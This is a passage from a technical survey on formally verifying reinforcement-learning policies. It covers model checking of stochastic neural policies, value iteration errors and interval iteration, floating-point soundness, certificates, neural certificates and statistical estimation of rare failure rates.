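His study of networks with weights written by language models used similarly small models, with 17 states for Frozen Lake, 8,560 for the taxi with two jobs and 14,551 for a simplified stock market. Two language models wrote nine networks each, and all 18 reached the best possible probability of success before any repairs. Gross counted a network as optimal if its probability was within 10⁻⁴ of the best, to allow for Storm's numerical error, so a taxi that fails once in 20,000 executions would have passed.

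### Policies that choose at random

Many training algorithms produce a network that gives each action a probability, and the agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extended COOL-MC to such policies. In each state, the method keeps every action with a probability above zero and adds all the next states these actions can produce. It multiplies the probability of each transition by the probability of the action. In the paper's example, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2, so "up" contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving from A to B.

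An earlier version of the tool kept only the most likely action in each state. This makes the chain smaller, but it can remove the failures the check is meant to find. Suppose the 0.001 in the "strained" row of the three-state chain comes from a policy that picks a ruinous action one time in a thousand. If the checker keeps only the most likely action, "strained" always leads back to "normal", and the computed failure probability is zero for every horizon.

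Gross and Spieker compared the two methods on three small games:

| Query | States, most likely action | Probability | Time | States, full policy | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road | 123 | 0.7 | 2.5 s | 496 | 0.7 | 11 s |
| Freeway: turn back to the start | 21 | 1.0 | 0.5 s | 272 | 1.0 | 6 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 8,192 | 0.0 | 146 s | 40,960 | 1.0 | 1,313 s |
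| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 625 | 0.84 | 1.5 s | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |

In Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the simplified check found no possibility of a collision, although the actual policy eventually has one with probability 1.0. That probability doesn't show how soon the collision happens, so a query with a step limit would have been more informative.

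Storm's own calculation took a negligible part of these times. The full policy reached every state of the MDP in all four cases, and building the whole Crazy Climber model without the network took 0.4 seconds, so almost all of the 22 minutes went into running the network and adding states one at a time. At about 32 milliseconds per state, a million states would take nine hours. Running the network on many states at once would probably be much faster.

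Keeping only the most likely action in each state is correct if the deployed agent always takes that action. The platelet network was trained with an algorithm that produces stochastic policies, but the chain built from it has one action per state. The 2.9% figure therefore applies to a blood bank that always places the order the network ranks highest.

### Solving for the probability

For a property with a step limit, the calculation works backwards from the bad states. Let x_k(s) be the probability of reaching a bad state within k steps from state s. Then

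- x_k(s) = 1 if s is bad
- x_0(s) = 0 if s is not bad
- x_k(s) = Σ_s′ P(s, s′) · x_(k−1)(s′) if s is not bad and k ≥ 1

For the three-state chain, the first rounds are:

| Steps | From normal | From strained | From bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.000001999 | 0.001000999 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.000002998 | 0.001001997 | 1 |

For example, the value for three steps from "normal" is 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.001. After 1,000 rounds the value is 0.0009975, just below the limit of 0.001 from the earlier example. Because the calculation only multiplies and adds non-negative numbers, rounding errors stay small relative to the result.

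### When value iteration stops too early

Without a step limit, value iteration has no fixed number of rounds, so it repeats the same recursion until the values seem to have settled. It usually stops when no value changes by more than some small ε, often 10⁻⁶, in a round. But a small change in one round doesn't guarantee that the remaining changes will be small in total.

A small addition to the three-state chain shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that each step in "normal" also has a one-in-a-million chance of finishing the task safely. The probability of staying in "normal" then falls to 0.998999. The chain eventually ends in either "bad" or "done", and the equations for the two remaining states are

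x(normal) = 0.998999 · x(normal) + 0.001 · x(strained)

x(strained) = 0.999 · x(normal) + 0.001

The solution is x(normal) = 0.5 and x(strained) = 0.5005. But in the third round of value iteration, neither value changes by as much as 10⁻⁶, so the algorithm stops and returns a failure probability of about 0.000002 instead of 0.5.

Measuring the change relative to the current value helps but does not solve the problem. With a relative ε of 10⁻⁶, value iteration runs for about 550,000 rounds on this chain and stops at about one third. Hartmanns (2021) recounts in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* that model checkers relied on such rules for roughly a decade. In 2014, Haddad and Monmege showed that the rules do not guarantee an error of at most ε.

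Interval iteration solves this problem by keeping two values for each state. The lower values start at 0 and rise, while the upper values start at 1 and fall. Both follow the same recursion, and the true probability always lies between them. The algorithm stops when the gap is small enough. After three rounds on the extended chain, the interval for "normal" runs from 0.000002 to 0.999997, so the calculation is clearly far from converged. When relative value iteration stops at a value of one third, the upper value in interval iteration is still about two thirds.

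Before the first round, the model checker must find the states that cannot reach "bad" and set their upper values to 0. Otherwise, a harmless state that loops forever would keep its initial upper value of 1. The checker finds these states by searching the transition graph, without any arithmetic. For an MDP with open choices, it must also merge some groups of states in which a policy could stay forever.

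Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, give a machine-checked proof that the interval shrinks to a single value if the arithmetic is exact. Let η be the smallest transition probability, and let I be a number of steps within which every state has a chance of reaching an end state. After i · I rounds, the width of the interval is at most

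(1 − η^I)^i

For the extended chain, η = 10⁻⁶ and I = 1, so 14.5 million rounds are enough to bring the width below one millionth of the true value, though in fact only about 7.3 million are needed. Running that many rounds is quick for four states but slow for a model with millions of states. Hartmanns mentions a benchmark with only 41 states that also needs seven million rounds. Small exit probabilities cause these high counts, and they are common in models of rare failures. For a chain as small as the four-state one, solving the equations directly is much faster.

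### Tolerances for tiny probabilities

If a tool guarantees an absolute error of at most 10⁻⁶ and the true failure probability is 10⁻⁹, the permitted error is a thousand times the probability, and the tool may return 0, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁶. The limit for the warehouse robots was a failure probability of 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per trip, so a tool with this tolerance could return 0 for a policy that exceeds the limit a hundredfold.

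A relative tolerance scales with the result. With lower value l and upper value u for the initial state, interval iteration should continue until

(u − l) / l ≤ ε

For a probability of 10⁻⁹ and ε = 10⁻⁶, the interval is then at most about 10⁻¹⁵ wide. While l is still 0, the left side counts as infinite and the algorithm continues.

The query also has to compute the probability of failure directly. When failures are rare, the probability of success is close to 1, so even a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows an error of about 10⁻⁶, and subtracting the result from 1 leaves the same error in the failure probability. P=? [ F bad ] is therefore a better query than P=? [ G ¬bad ]. The queries in Gross's study of networks with weights written by language models compute the probability of success, which is sensible for finding a policy that completes its task but not for measuring a failure rate below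 one in ten thousand.

### When "sound" algorithms return a false result

The guarantee of interval iteration assumes exact arithmetic, but model checkers normally use double-precision floating-point numbers. These have about 16 significant digits, so model checkers round each result to the nearest number they can store.

Hartmanns tested the consequences on a small chain, adapted from an example published in 2008. The chain has a parameter γ for some of its probabilities and a number n of extra states, and it reaches its target with probability

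1/2 + γ^(n+2)

He set γ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1, so that the true probability was 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸, and asked whether it was at most 1/2. The correct answer is "false", but the next double-precision number above 1/2 is about 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁶, so the true probability rounds to 1/2.

PRISM and Storm both reported the false claim as true in their default settings. Storm also did so with the option for sound algorithms, and the model checker mcsta gave the wrong answer with interval iteration. PRISM's answer with interval iteration depended on ε and was correct when ε was 10⁻¹¹ or larger. PRISM and Storm gave the correct answer when Hartmanns requested exact fractions. These results are for the versions available in 2021.

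An error of 10⁻¹⁸ next to a limit of 1/2 has no practical importance, but the example matters because a "sound" algorithm gave a wrong answer. The example does not depend on unusually small probabilities in the model, since γ = 0.1 and n = 16 give the same total. Hartmanns notes that real protocols often contain such chains of repeated attempts.

Larger errors also occur. For a 2020 comparison of verification tools, mcsta ran value iteration until the stored numbers stopped changing. In 9 of 44 cases, the result was still further from the true value than the comparison allowed.

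Floating-point arithmetic can represent 10⁻¹⁸ and loses it only when adding it to a much larger number, such as 1/2. A success probability of 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ rounds to exactly 1, which is another reason to compute the failure probability directly.

### Directed rounding and exact fractions

Hartmanns addresses the rounding problem with a version of interval iteration that rounds every operation on a lower value down and every operation on an upper value up. It rounds the transition probabilities the same way, because even 1/10 has no exact binary form. The true probability then always lies inside the interval, though rounding may stop the interval from shrinking before it reaches the requested width. On the chain with the excess of 10⁻¹⁸, his versions return "unknown", which is the right result when the limit lies inside the interval.

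The slowdown from safe rounding depends on the processor. On a recent Intel laptop, switching the rounding direction for every state roughly doubled the run time, and using the standard library function to switch made it much longer. Updating all the lower values and then all the upper values requires only two switches per iteration, which removed almost all of the slowdown. Newer processors can specify the rounding direction within each instruction, and on these the version with safe rounding ran about as fast as the ordinary one.

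Computing with exact fractions avoids rounding. For the extended chain, an exact solver returns 1/2. But the fractions can become very long during the calculation, which limits the method to smaller models. The induced chain of a single policy may be small enough even when the full MDP is not.

### Certificates and verified code

Even a correct algorithm can have a faulty implementation. A model checker can address this by producing a certificate, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can check. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates for upper and lower bounds on reachability probabilities.

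For a Markov chain, a certificate for an upper bound assigns each state a number x(s) between 0 and 1, with x(s) = 1 for bad states. The checker tests one inequality for every other state:

Σ_s′ P(s, s′) · x(s′) ≤ x(s)

If all of these hold, the true failure probability from s is at most x(s). Value iteration can start at 0, which is at most x. If the current values are at most x, the next values are at most the left side of the inequality, which is itself at most x. The values therefore never exceed x, however long the iteration runs.

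On the extended chain, x(normal) = 0.5 and x(strained) = 0.5005 pass this test. Relative value iteration stopped at one third for "normal". The checker would reject that value because the left side would be at least 0.3333336, which is more than one third.

A certificate for a lower bound needs a ranking function as well as the reversed inequality. With the inequality alone, a harmless state that only loops back to itself would pass with x = 1, because the average over its next states is also 1. The ranking function gives bad states a rank of 0 and must give every other state with x(s) > 0 a finite rank at least one higher than the lowest rank among its next states. The looping state can't meet this condition, because its rank would have to be higher than itself.

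Chatterjee and colleagues check the inequalities with exact fractions. Ordinary interval iteration often failed this check because of rounding. Directed rounding helped, as did "smoothing", which mixes each new value with part of the old one. Using exact policy iteration or interval iteration with both remedies, Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark cases within 15 minutes each. Certificates usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, while runs on models with more than ten million usually timed out. With certification, exact policy iteration usually took less than twice as long, and interval iteration took about 1.5 to 4 times as long.

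They also proved the certificates correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated a checker from the proof. The checker usually takes less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states. During development, the certificates revealed bugs in Storm's new code.

Kohlen and colleagues verified the algorithm itself. They started from a mathematical definition of interval iteration and derived low-level code with directed rounding, proving every stage correct in Isabelle/HOL. The code runs inside mcsta at a speed they describe as competitive with the leading tools. The proof guarantees that the true probability lies between the two bounds after any number of iterations, but not that the rounded bounds will ever get close together. Such proofs are worthwhile because written arguments can also contain mistakes. The published pseudocode of another "sound" algorithm had an omission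 that affected only one of 78 benchmark models.

None of these proofs covers the construction of the induced chain. Chatterjee and colleagues leave the translation from the PRISM language unverified, and when the policy is learned, the network's actions can also be encoded incorrectly in the chain. If a programming error swaps two of the network's inputs, the checker will certify a correct probability for the wrong policy.

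### Reading a reported probability

The platelet model's figure of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ is a good test case for the questions to ask about any tiny probability:

1. Which policy does it describe? Here it is the best possible policy, not the trained network. For a network that picks at random, the chain has to include every action with a positive probability.
2. What counts as bad, and within how many steps? Here it is an empty stock within 200 steps, which leaves out shortages that come just before a delivery.
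3. Did the tool compute the failure probability directly, or did someone subtract a success probability from 1?
4. If there is no step limit, did the tool enclose the true value from both sides, and was the tolerance relative?
5. Did the tool use exact fractions, directed rounding or ordinary rounding? With ordinary rounding, a figure very close to the limit should count as undecided.
6. Has a certificate checker or a second tool confirmed the result?
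7. How likely are the events that the model leaves out? The platelet model cuts off demand at 20 units a day. With the model's average of 8 units for Wednesdays, a full Poisson distribution would exceed 20 with a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁵. Over the 14 Wednesdays in 100 days, this adds up to about 0.0013, or four million times the reported figure. Not every such day would empty the stock, but the model cannot support a claim of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ about real demand. The trained network's 2.9% would change very little.

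## Upper bounds for neural policies with continuous states

Exact checking needs a list of states. Many learned policies control physical systems whose state consists of real numbers, such as the position and speed of a car, and no program can list every possible value. Rounding the numbers gives a finite list, but it is usually very long, and a result for the rounded states proves nothing about the values in between. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Bacci (2021) compared his method with listing every state to three decimal places. He stopped the comparison at six steps because listing the states for longer horizons took more than five hours.

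The alternative is to reason about whole regions of states at once and compute a sound upper bound on the failure probability. A bound below the limit proves that the policy meets the property, but if the bound is above the limit, the policy may or may not meet it.

### Proofs that no execution is bad

The strongest possible upper bound is zero. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) look for proofs of this bound in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. Their agent is a ReLU network that picks one action per state, and their environment can respond to each action in several ways. These responses have no assigned probabilities, so a proof has to cover all of them. The properties are written in a bounded version of CTL, in which AXᵏ φ means that φ holds after k steps on every execution, and EXᵏ φ means that φ holds after k steps on at least one. Without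 a bound on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable even if the environment is deterministic, because two real-valued variables can store the whole memory of a computer program.

With the bound, the problem becomes a search for a solution to a set of linear constraints. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solves such constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit with input x between l and u, and output y, needs one variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

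y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u · δ, y ≤ x − l · (1 − δ)

These constraints force y = x if δ = 1 and y = 0 if δ = 0. The tool writes such constraints for every unit, adds the environment's response, repeats this for k steps and requires the last state to be unsafe. Any solution is a concrete bad execution. If there is no solution, no starting state in the region leads to a violation at step k.

Akintunde and colleagues tested this on VerticalCAS, a system of nine small networks that advises a pilot once a second how to avoid another aircraft. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot is descending towards it. After each advisory the modelled pilot picks one of three accelerations, which gives 729 combinations over six seconds. At a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the tool proved that the aircraft remain more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the first six steps. The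 check took 0.6 seconds for one step and 13 minutes for six, with eight parallel processes. At 22.5 feet per second, the tool found an execution that breaks the 100-foot separation. The network advises a climb every second and the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, but after three seconds the vertical distance is only 97.7 feet. The aircraft are still 22 seconds apart horizontally, so there is time to recover. Some advisories allow any acceleration within a range, but the model includes only three values from it, so the proofs do not cover the rest.

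*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended this work to full LTL and to agents with memory, such as recurrent networks. Its procedure can settle some properties over unlimited time, though no procedure can settle them all. To prove "always safe", it searches for an invariant, a set of safe states that includes all the starting states and that the system cannot leave. To refute "eventually done", it searches for an execution that returns to an earlier state without having finished, since the system can repeat that loop forever. In Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the procedure took less than 12 seconds to prove that one recurrent policy keeps the pole up indefinitely. The proof holds for a cart that starts in the centre with the pole upright, under a piecewise-linear approximation of the equations of motion. For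 a different policy, the procedure reached its time limit of 10,000 seconds on two of the four angle limits tested.

Their tool first tries bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper bound for each variable from one step to the next. This is much faster than MILP but can be very loose. In their example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ take any values between 0 and 1 at each step, and the network updates a stored value z, initially 0:

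z′ = ReLU( ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) + z )

The first term never exceeds x₁ + x₂, so z stays at 0. Bound propagation uses only the separate range of each term. The first term can be as high as 1 and the sum as low as 0, though never both at once, so the upper bound on z rises to 1, 2 and 3 over three steps. MILP encodes the relation between the terms and proves that z is 0.

### Policies that can take any action

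In both papers the network picks a single action in each state. Policies that pick at random usually get their probabilities from the softmax function:

π(a | s) = e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b)

Here z_a is the network's score for action a. An exponential is never zero, so every action has a positive probability in every state. A proof that no execution is bad must therefore cover every sequence of actions, however unlikely, and can succeed only if no policy could fail from those starting states within the horizon. For a softmax policy, it is more useful to ask how probable the bad sequences are.

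### Intervals of probability

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute a sound upper bound for policies of this kind. They assume that the environment is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The method builds an abstraction in the form of an interval MDP, which gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number:

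1. Cover the starting states with a polyhedron, a region with flat sides.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action within that region.
3. If the bounds for some action are too far apart, split the region and repeat step 2 for each piece.
4. For each piece and each action, compute a polyhedron that encloses all the possible next states.
5. Treat these polyhedra as new regions, and continue for k steps.
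6. Compute the highest failure probability that the intervals allow.

Step 2 uses MILP to find the lowest and highest score of each action in the region. The upper bound on an action's probability combines its highest score with the lowest scores of the others, and the lower bound does the reverse. For example, suppose the score for "accelerate" lies between −2 and 0, and the score for "brake" between 3 and 5. The probability of accelerating is then at most e⁰/(e⁰ + e³), or about 0.047, and at least e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁵), or about 0.0009. The true range may be narrower, because the extreme scores may occur in different states.

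In step 3, the tool samples 1,000 states from the region and looks up the policy's probabilities there. It then splits the region where doing so best separates states with high and low probabilities. The samples affect only where the tool splits the region and whether it splits early. The final bounds come from MILP, so an unlucky sample cannot make them unsound.

Step 6 works backwards, like the calculation for a finite chain, but takes the worst case at every point. Let u_k(R) be the bound for region R with k steps left. It is 1 if R contains any failure state. Otherwise u_0(R) = 0, and for k ≥ 1

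u_k(R) = max Σ_R′ p(R′) · u_(k−1)(R′)

where the maximum is over the pieces of R and over all probabilities p that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. Every real state belongs to one of the pieces, and its real action probabilities lie within the intervals, so the maximum is never below the true value. If accelerating leads to a certain crash and braking is safe, the region in the example gets a bound of 0.047. It gets the same bound if the policy's true probability of accelerating never exceeds 0.005.

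### Benchmarks and run times

Bacci and Parker tested three small control problems, each with a network of two hidden layers: hitting a ball to keep it bouncing, keeping a car from running into the car ahead, and balancing a pendulum. The table gives some of their results. "Spread" is the largest gap between an action's lower and upper probability that the tool accepts without splitting. "Merging" means that the tool reuses an older region when a new one lies inside it, which saves work but adds states.

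| Problem | Steps | Shape | Spread | Merging | Bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, few starting speeds | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, more starting speeds | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, more starting speeds | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, more starting speeds | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
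| Car | 7 | rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| Car | 7 | rectangles | 0.33 | no | 0.040 | 176 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

The third and fourth rows describe the same policy as the second, so the second row's bound of 0.63 is due entirely to the method. More flexible shapes do not always give tighter bounds. For the car, polyhedra that Bacci and Parker fitted to the network's decisions gave a bound of 0.47, while octagons gave 0.078, probably because the fitted shapes grouped larger areas together.

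For a softmax policy, a bound of exactly zero means that no sequence of actions can stop the ball within 20 steps, so an untrained policy would pass the same check.

The smallest bound above zero is 0.006, far above one in a million. With an accepted spread of 0.1, a region's interval for the probability of a ruinous action may run from 0.000001 to 0.1, and the worst-case calculation uses 0.1. To certify that a failure is rare, the tool would have to keep splitting regions until the upper end was tiny wherever a wrong action matters. The horizons, typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours, are also short compared with the 1,200 steps of one warehouse robot trip.

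### How looseness grows with the horizon

Each step starts from the enclosure that the previous step produced, so excess area at one step produces more at the next. Suppose the true set of states is a square that the system rotates by 45 degrees at every step without enlarging it. The smallest upright rectangle around the rotated square is √2 times as wide, and the next step rotates that rectangle. After 20 steps the enclosure is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as wide as the true set and may well overlap the unsafe region. Octagons also have diagonal sides, so they can enclose the rotated square exactly at every step.

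The error from loose probability bounds also accumulates over steps. If a policy takes a ruinous action with probability 0.001 at each step, it fails within seven steps with probability 0.007. If the upper bound on the per-step probability is 0.047, the seven-step bound is 1 − 0.953⁷, or about 0.29. The gap between the bound and the true probability grows from 0.046 after one step to 0.28 after seven.

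Splitting the regions more finely counteracts both effects, but each split adds regions at every later step. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues describe the same trade-off for methods that propagate reachable sets without probabilities.

### Certificates from supermartingales

A certificate can avoid the unfolding altogether. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. The finite-chain certificates described earlier are an example, since each state's number is at least the average over its next states. For continuous states, one looks for a function V that assigns every state a non-negative number and satisfies three conditions:

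- V(s) ≤ α in every starting state.
- V(s) ≥ β in every unsafe state.
- In every other state, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(s).

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most α/β. If we freeze each execution when it enters an unsafe state, the expected value of V starts at α or less and never rises, so it is at most α after n steps. V is at least β for frozen executions and at least 0 for all others, so its expected value is also at least β times the probability of having failed by step n. That probability is therefore at most α/β for every n, so the bound also holds without a step limit.

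Consider a robot whose distance x from its path halves with probability 0.8 at each step and doubles with probability 0.2. It starts at most 1 millimetre off the path, and a distance of 1,000 millimetres or more is unsafe. With V(x) = x, the expected next value is 0.8 · x/2 + 0.2 · 2x = 0.8x, so V is a valid certificate and gives a bound of 1/1,000. With V(x) = x², the expected next value is 0.8 · x²/4 + 0.2 · 4x² = x². This equals the current value, which is the largest value allowed, so V is still valid. It gives a bound of 1/1,000², or one in a million, which is a thousand times tighter. The true probability from a start at 1 millimetre is 0.25¹⁰, about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

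No such certificate can give a bound below 1 for the three-state chain, because the chain is certain to reach "bad" eventually. If the expected value is instead allowed to rise by a small amount c per step, the bound over k steps becomes (α + ck)/β. Setting V to 0 in "normal", 0.001 in "strained" and 1 in "bad" works with c = 10⁻⁶. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.001 and the true probability is 0.0009975.

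For a neural policy, nobody can guess V by hand, so researchers train a second network to represent it. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space and returns any states that violate them. Training continues with those states until the check succeeds. Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that this approach moves the verification problem to the certificate rather than removing it. A common check tests the conditions on a grid of points and requires them to hold by a margin large enough to cover the states in between. This margin grows with the network's Lipschitz constant, a bound on how steeply its output can change.

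Steepness is a particular problem for rare failures, because certifying a failure probability of one in a million requires V to rise from 1 in the starting states to 1,000,000 in the unsafe ones. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2025) trains the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. It also computes tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The highest probability it verifies for reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states is 99.9999%, or at most one failure in a million, counting executions that never reach the target as failures. The disturbances in the paper's models are random with a known distribution, so the figure depends on that distribution being right.

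### Counting unsafe inputs

Some methods leave out the environment and measure how much of a network's input space is unsafe. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as counting the inputs in a given region for which the network's output violates a property. The "violation rate" is this count divided by the number of inputs in the region. Rounding the inputs to a fixed number of decimal places makes the count finite.

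Counting a network's violating inputs is complete for #P, the class of problems that count solutions when each solution is easy to check. The proof builds "and", "or" and "not" out of ReLU units, so that a network can evaluate any logical formula of a standard type. Each assignment that makes the formula true corresponds to exactly one violating input. Counting the inputs is therefore as hard as counting the assignments, which is a well-known #P-complete problem.

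An exact algorithm splits the input region in half until a verifier can show that each part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For networks with two inputs this took more than three hours, and for networks with five inputs it had not finished after 24. The approximate method, CountingProVe, works as follows:

1. Sample some violating inputs and split the region so that about half of them fall on each side.
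2. Keep one side at random and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count.
4. After s splits, multiply the count by 2^s, and reduce the result slightly by a factor of 2^(−β).

Each violating input survives all s splits with probability 2^(−s), so multiplying the number of survivors by 2^s gives the right count on average, however uneven the splits are. The method then divides this estimate by 2^β, and by Markov's inequality the result is too high with probability at most 2^(−β). The lowest result of t independent runs is too high only if every run's result is, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this gives a lower bound on the violation rate with 99.2% confidence. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound.

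Marzari and colleagues applied the method to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. One property concerns the networks' advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and 34 of the networks violate it for at least one input. One of these networks had a violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%. On average, the intervals were 2.8 percentage points wide and took about four hours to compute. An ordinary verifier returns a single violating input in about eight seconds but cannot determine whether there are more.

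The method cannot distinguish rare violations from none. All 45 networks satisfy another property, yet the upper bounds for the five networks reported were between 2.26% and 2.88%. The factor 2^(−β) alone accounts for about 1.4 percentage points of each bound. Reducing this contribution to one in a million at the same confidence would take about 4.9 million runs instead of 350, or more than five years at the reported speed. An ordinary verifier can prove in a minute or two that there are no violations.

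Even an exact violation rate is not a failure rate. Marzari and colleagues note that it can serve as an estimate of the probability of an unsafe action, but this is correct only if all inputs are equally likely. In operation, the share of unsafe decisions is

Σ_x μ(x) · [x is unsafe]

where μ(x) is the share of steps at which the policy receives input x, and the bracket is 1 for unsafe inputs and 0 for all others. The policy's own actions determine μ. In the three-state chain, "bad" is one of three states, so a uniform count gives 33%, but the chain spends only about one step in a million there. The error can also go the other way. If a single input in a billion is unsafe but every execution starts with it, the policy makes an unsafe decision in every execution. Some unsafe decisions cause no harm because the agent can still recover, and a count of inputs cannot show which ones.

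The violation rate is still useful for comparing networks on the same property, or for finding regions of unsafe inputs to add to the training data.

### Telling a dangerous policy from a loose bound

If a tool returns an upper bound of 0.63 and the limit is 0.01, the easiest way to find out whether the policy is at fault is to keep the policy and change the method. For the ball, switching from rectangles to octagons reduced the bound from 0.63 to 0 and took only three more minutes. If the bound keeps falling as the regions get smaller, much of it came from the method's approximation. A bound that stays the same is harder to interpret. The pendulum's bound of 0.057 did not change when Bacci and Parker turned off merging, but their runs with a smaller spread timed out, so nobody knows how much of it reflects the policy's true failure probability.

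Showing that a policy is dangerous requires a lower bound on its failure probability, which the interval MDP does not supply. Choosing the lowest probabilities in the intervals gives a smaller number, but Bacci and Parker warn that it may exceed the true value. Simulation can quickly expose a very loose upper bound. If the true failure probability from some starting state were 0.63, the chance of no failures in 100 runs from there would be about 10⁻⁴³. The runs have to start in the region with the highest bound, and even then they can miss a small group of bad starting states.

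A single failing execution can also provide a lower bound on the failure probability. In a deterministic environment, the execution's probability is the product of the probabilities the policy assigns to its actions. Suppose the car crashes if it accelerates seven times in a row, and the policy accelerates with probability 0.6 each time. The failure probability from that starting state is then at least 0.6⁷, or about 0.028. An upper bound of 0.031 could therefore be too high by only about 0.003, and the policy would need retraining.

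Some starting states lead to failure under any policy. Bacci marks some starting states of the ball as bound to fail because the ball is out of the agent's reach. In the car problem, the car can start 3 metres behind the other one and 4 metres per second faster, and it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It needs 8 metres to match the other car's speed, so it crashes after about 0.84 seconds. The bound of 0.031 can hold for this start only if the seven steps end before then. With a longer horizon, the worst-case failure probability is 1, and no retraining or finer splitting can reduce it. Computing a separate bound for each part of the starting region, as Bacci does for some of his benchmarks, reveals such states. The engineer can then exclude them from the permitted starting states, provided that something in the real system keeps the car out of them.

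## Estimating failure rates by simulation

When a model has too many states to list and the upper bounds are too loose, a tester can still use statistical model checking, which means running the policy in the environment model many times and counting the runs that fail. The memory it needs does not depend on the number of states, and D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that it easily handles models with billions of states. However, the method takes a lot of computation when failures are rare, because almost every run ends without one.

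### The cost of plain sampling

If a policy fails with probability p in each execution, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. A tester who sees n runs without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three". Showing with the same confidence that p is at most one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

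The warehouse robots had a failure limit of 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per trip, and checking it requires about 405 million trips. If one simulated trip takes a second, 1,000 processors can run them all in just under five days. The real fleet makes 1.35 million trips a quarter, so it would need about 75 years.

A good policy can also fail this test. A policy with p = 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the one-in-a-million limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in three million runs. After one failure in n runs, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7/n, so a test that allows one failure needs 4.7 million runs. The tester has to choose between the two tests in advance. A tester who plans the shorter test but extends it to 4.7 million runs if there is a failure will approve a policy with p = 10⁻⁶ about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

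Testing many versions of a policy causes a similar problem. If 20 retrained versions all have p = 10⁻⁶, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. D'Argenio and colleagues address this problem when comparing many policies by dividing the permitted error among the comparisons. With 20 versions, each test may err with probability 0.0025, which raises the bound from 3/n to 6/n, so keeping the same bound takes twice as many runs.

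Estimating p takes far more runs than bounding it. The relative standard error of a plain estimate is

√( (1 − p) / (n · p) )

so a relative error of ε requires about 1/(p · ε²) runs, as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. For p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10%, that is 100 million runs, which contain about 100 failures. A 95% interval of plus or minus 10% takes nearly four times as many.

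#### Intervals that are wrong too often

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that many tools use unsound statistics and produce incorrect results more often than they claim. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, shows how this can happen. Suppose the failure probability p is 10⁻⁶ and the tester makes a million runs. There is a 37% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the estimate and its standard error are both zero and the interval contains only zero. The nominal 95% interval therefore misses p more than a third of the time.

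Some sound confidence intervals require more simulation runs than necessary. One common method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for the small variance of rare events, and would need 1.8 × 10¹⁴ runs to estimate p to within 10⁻⁷. The exact binomial interval, which is calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of failures, is also sound but needs fewer runs.

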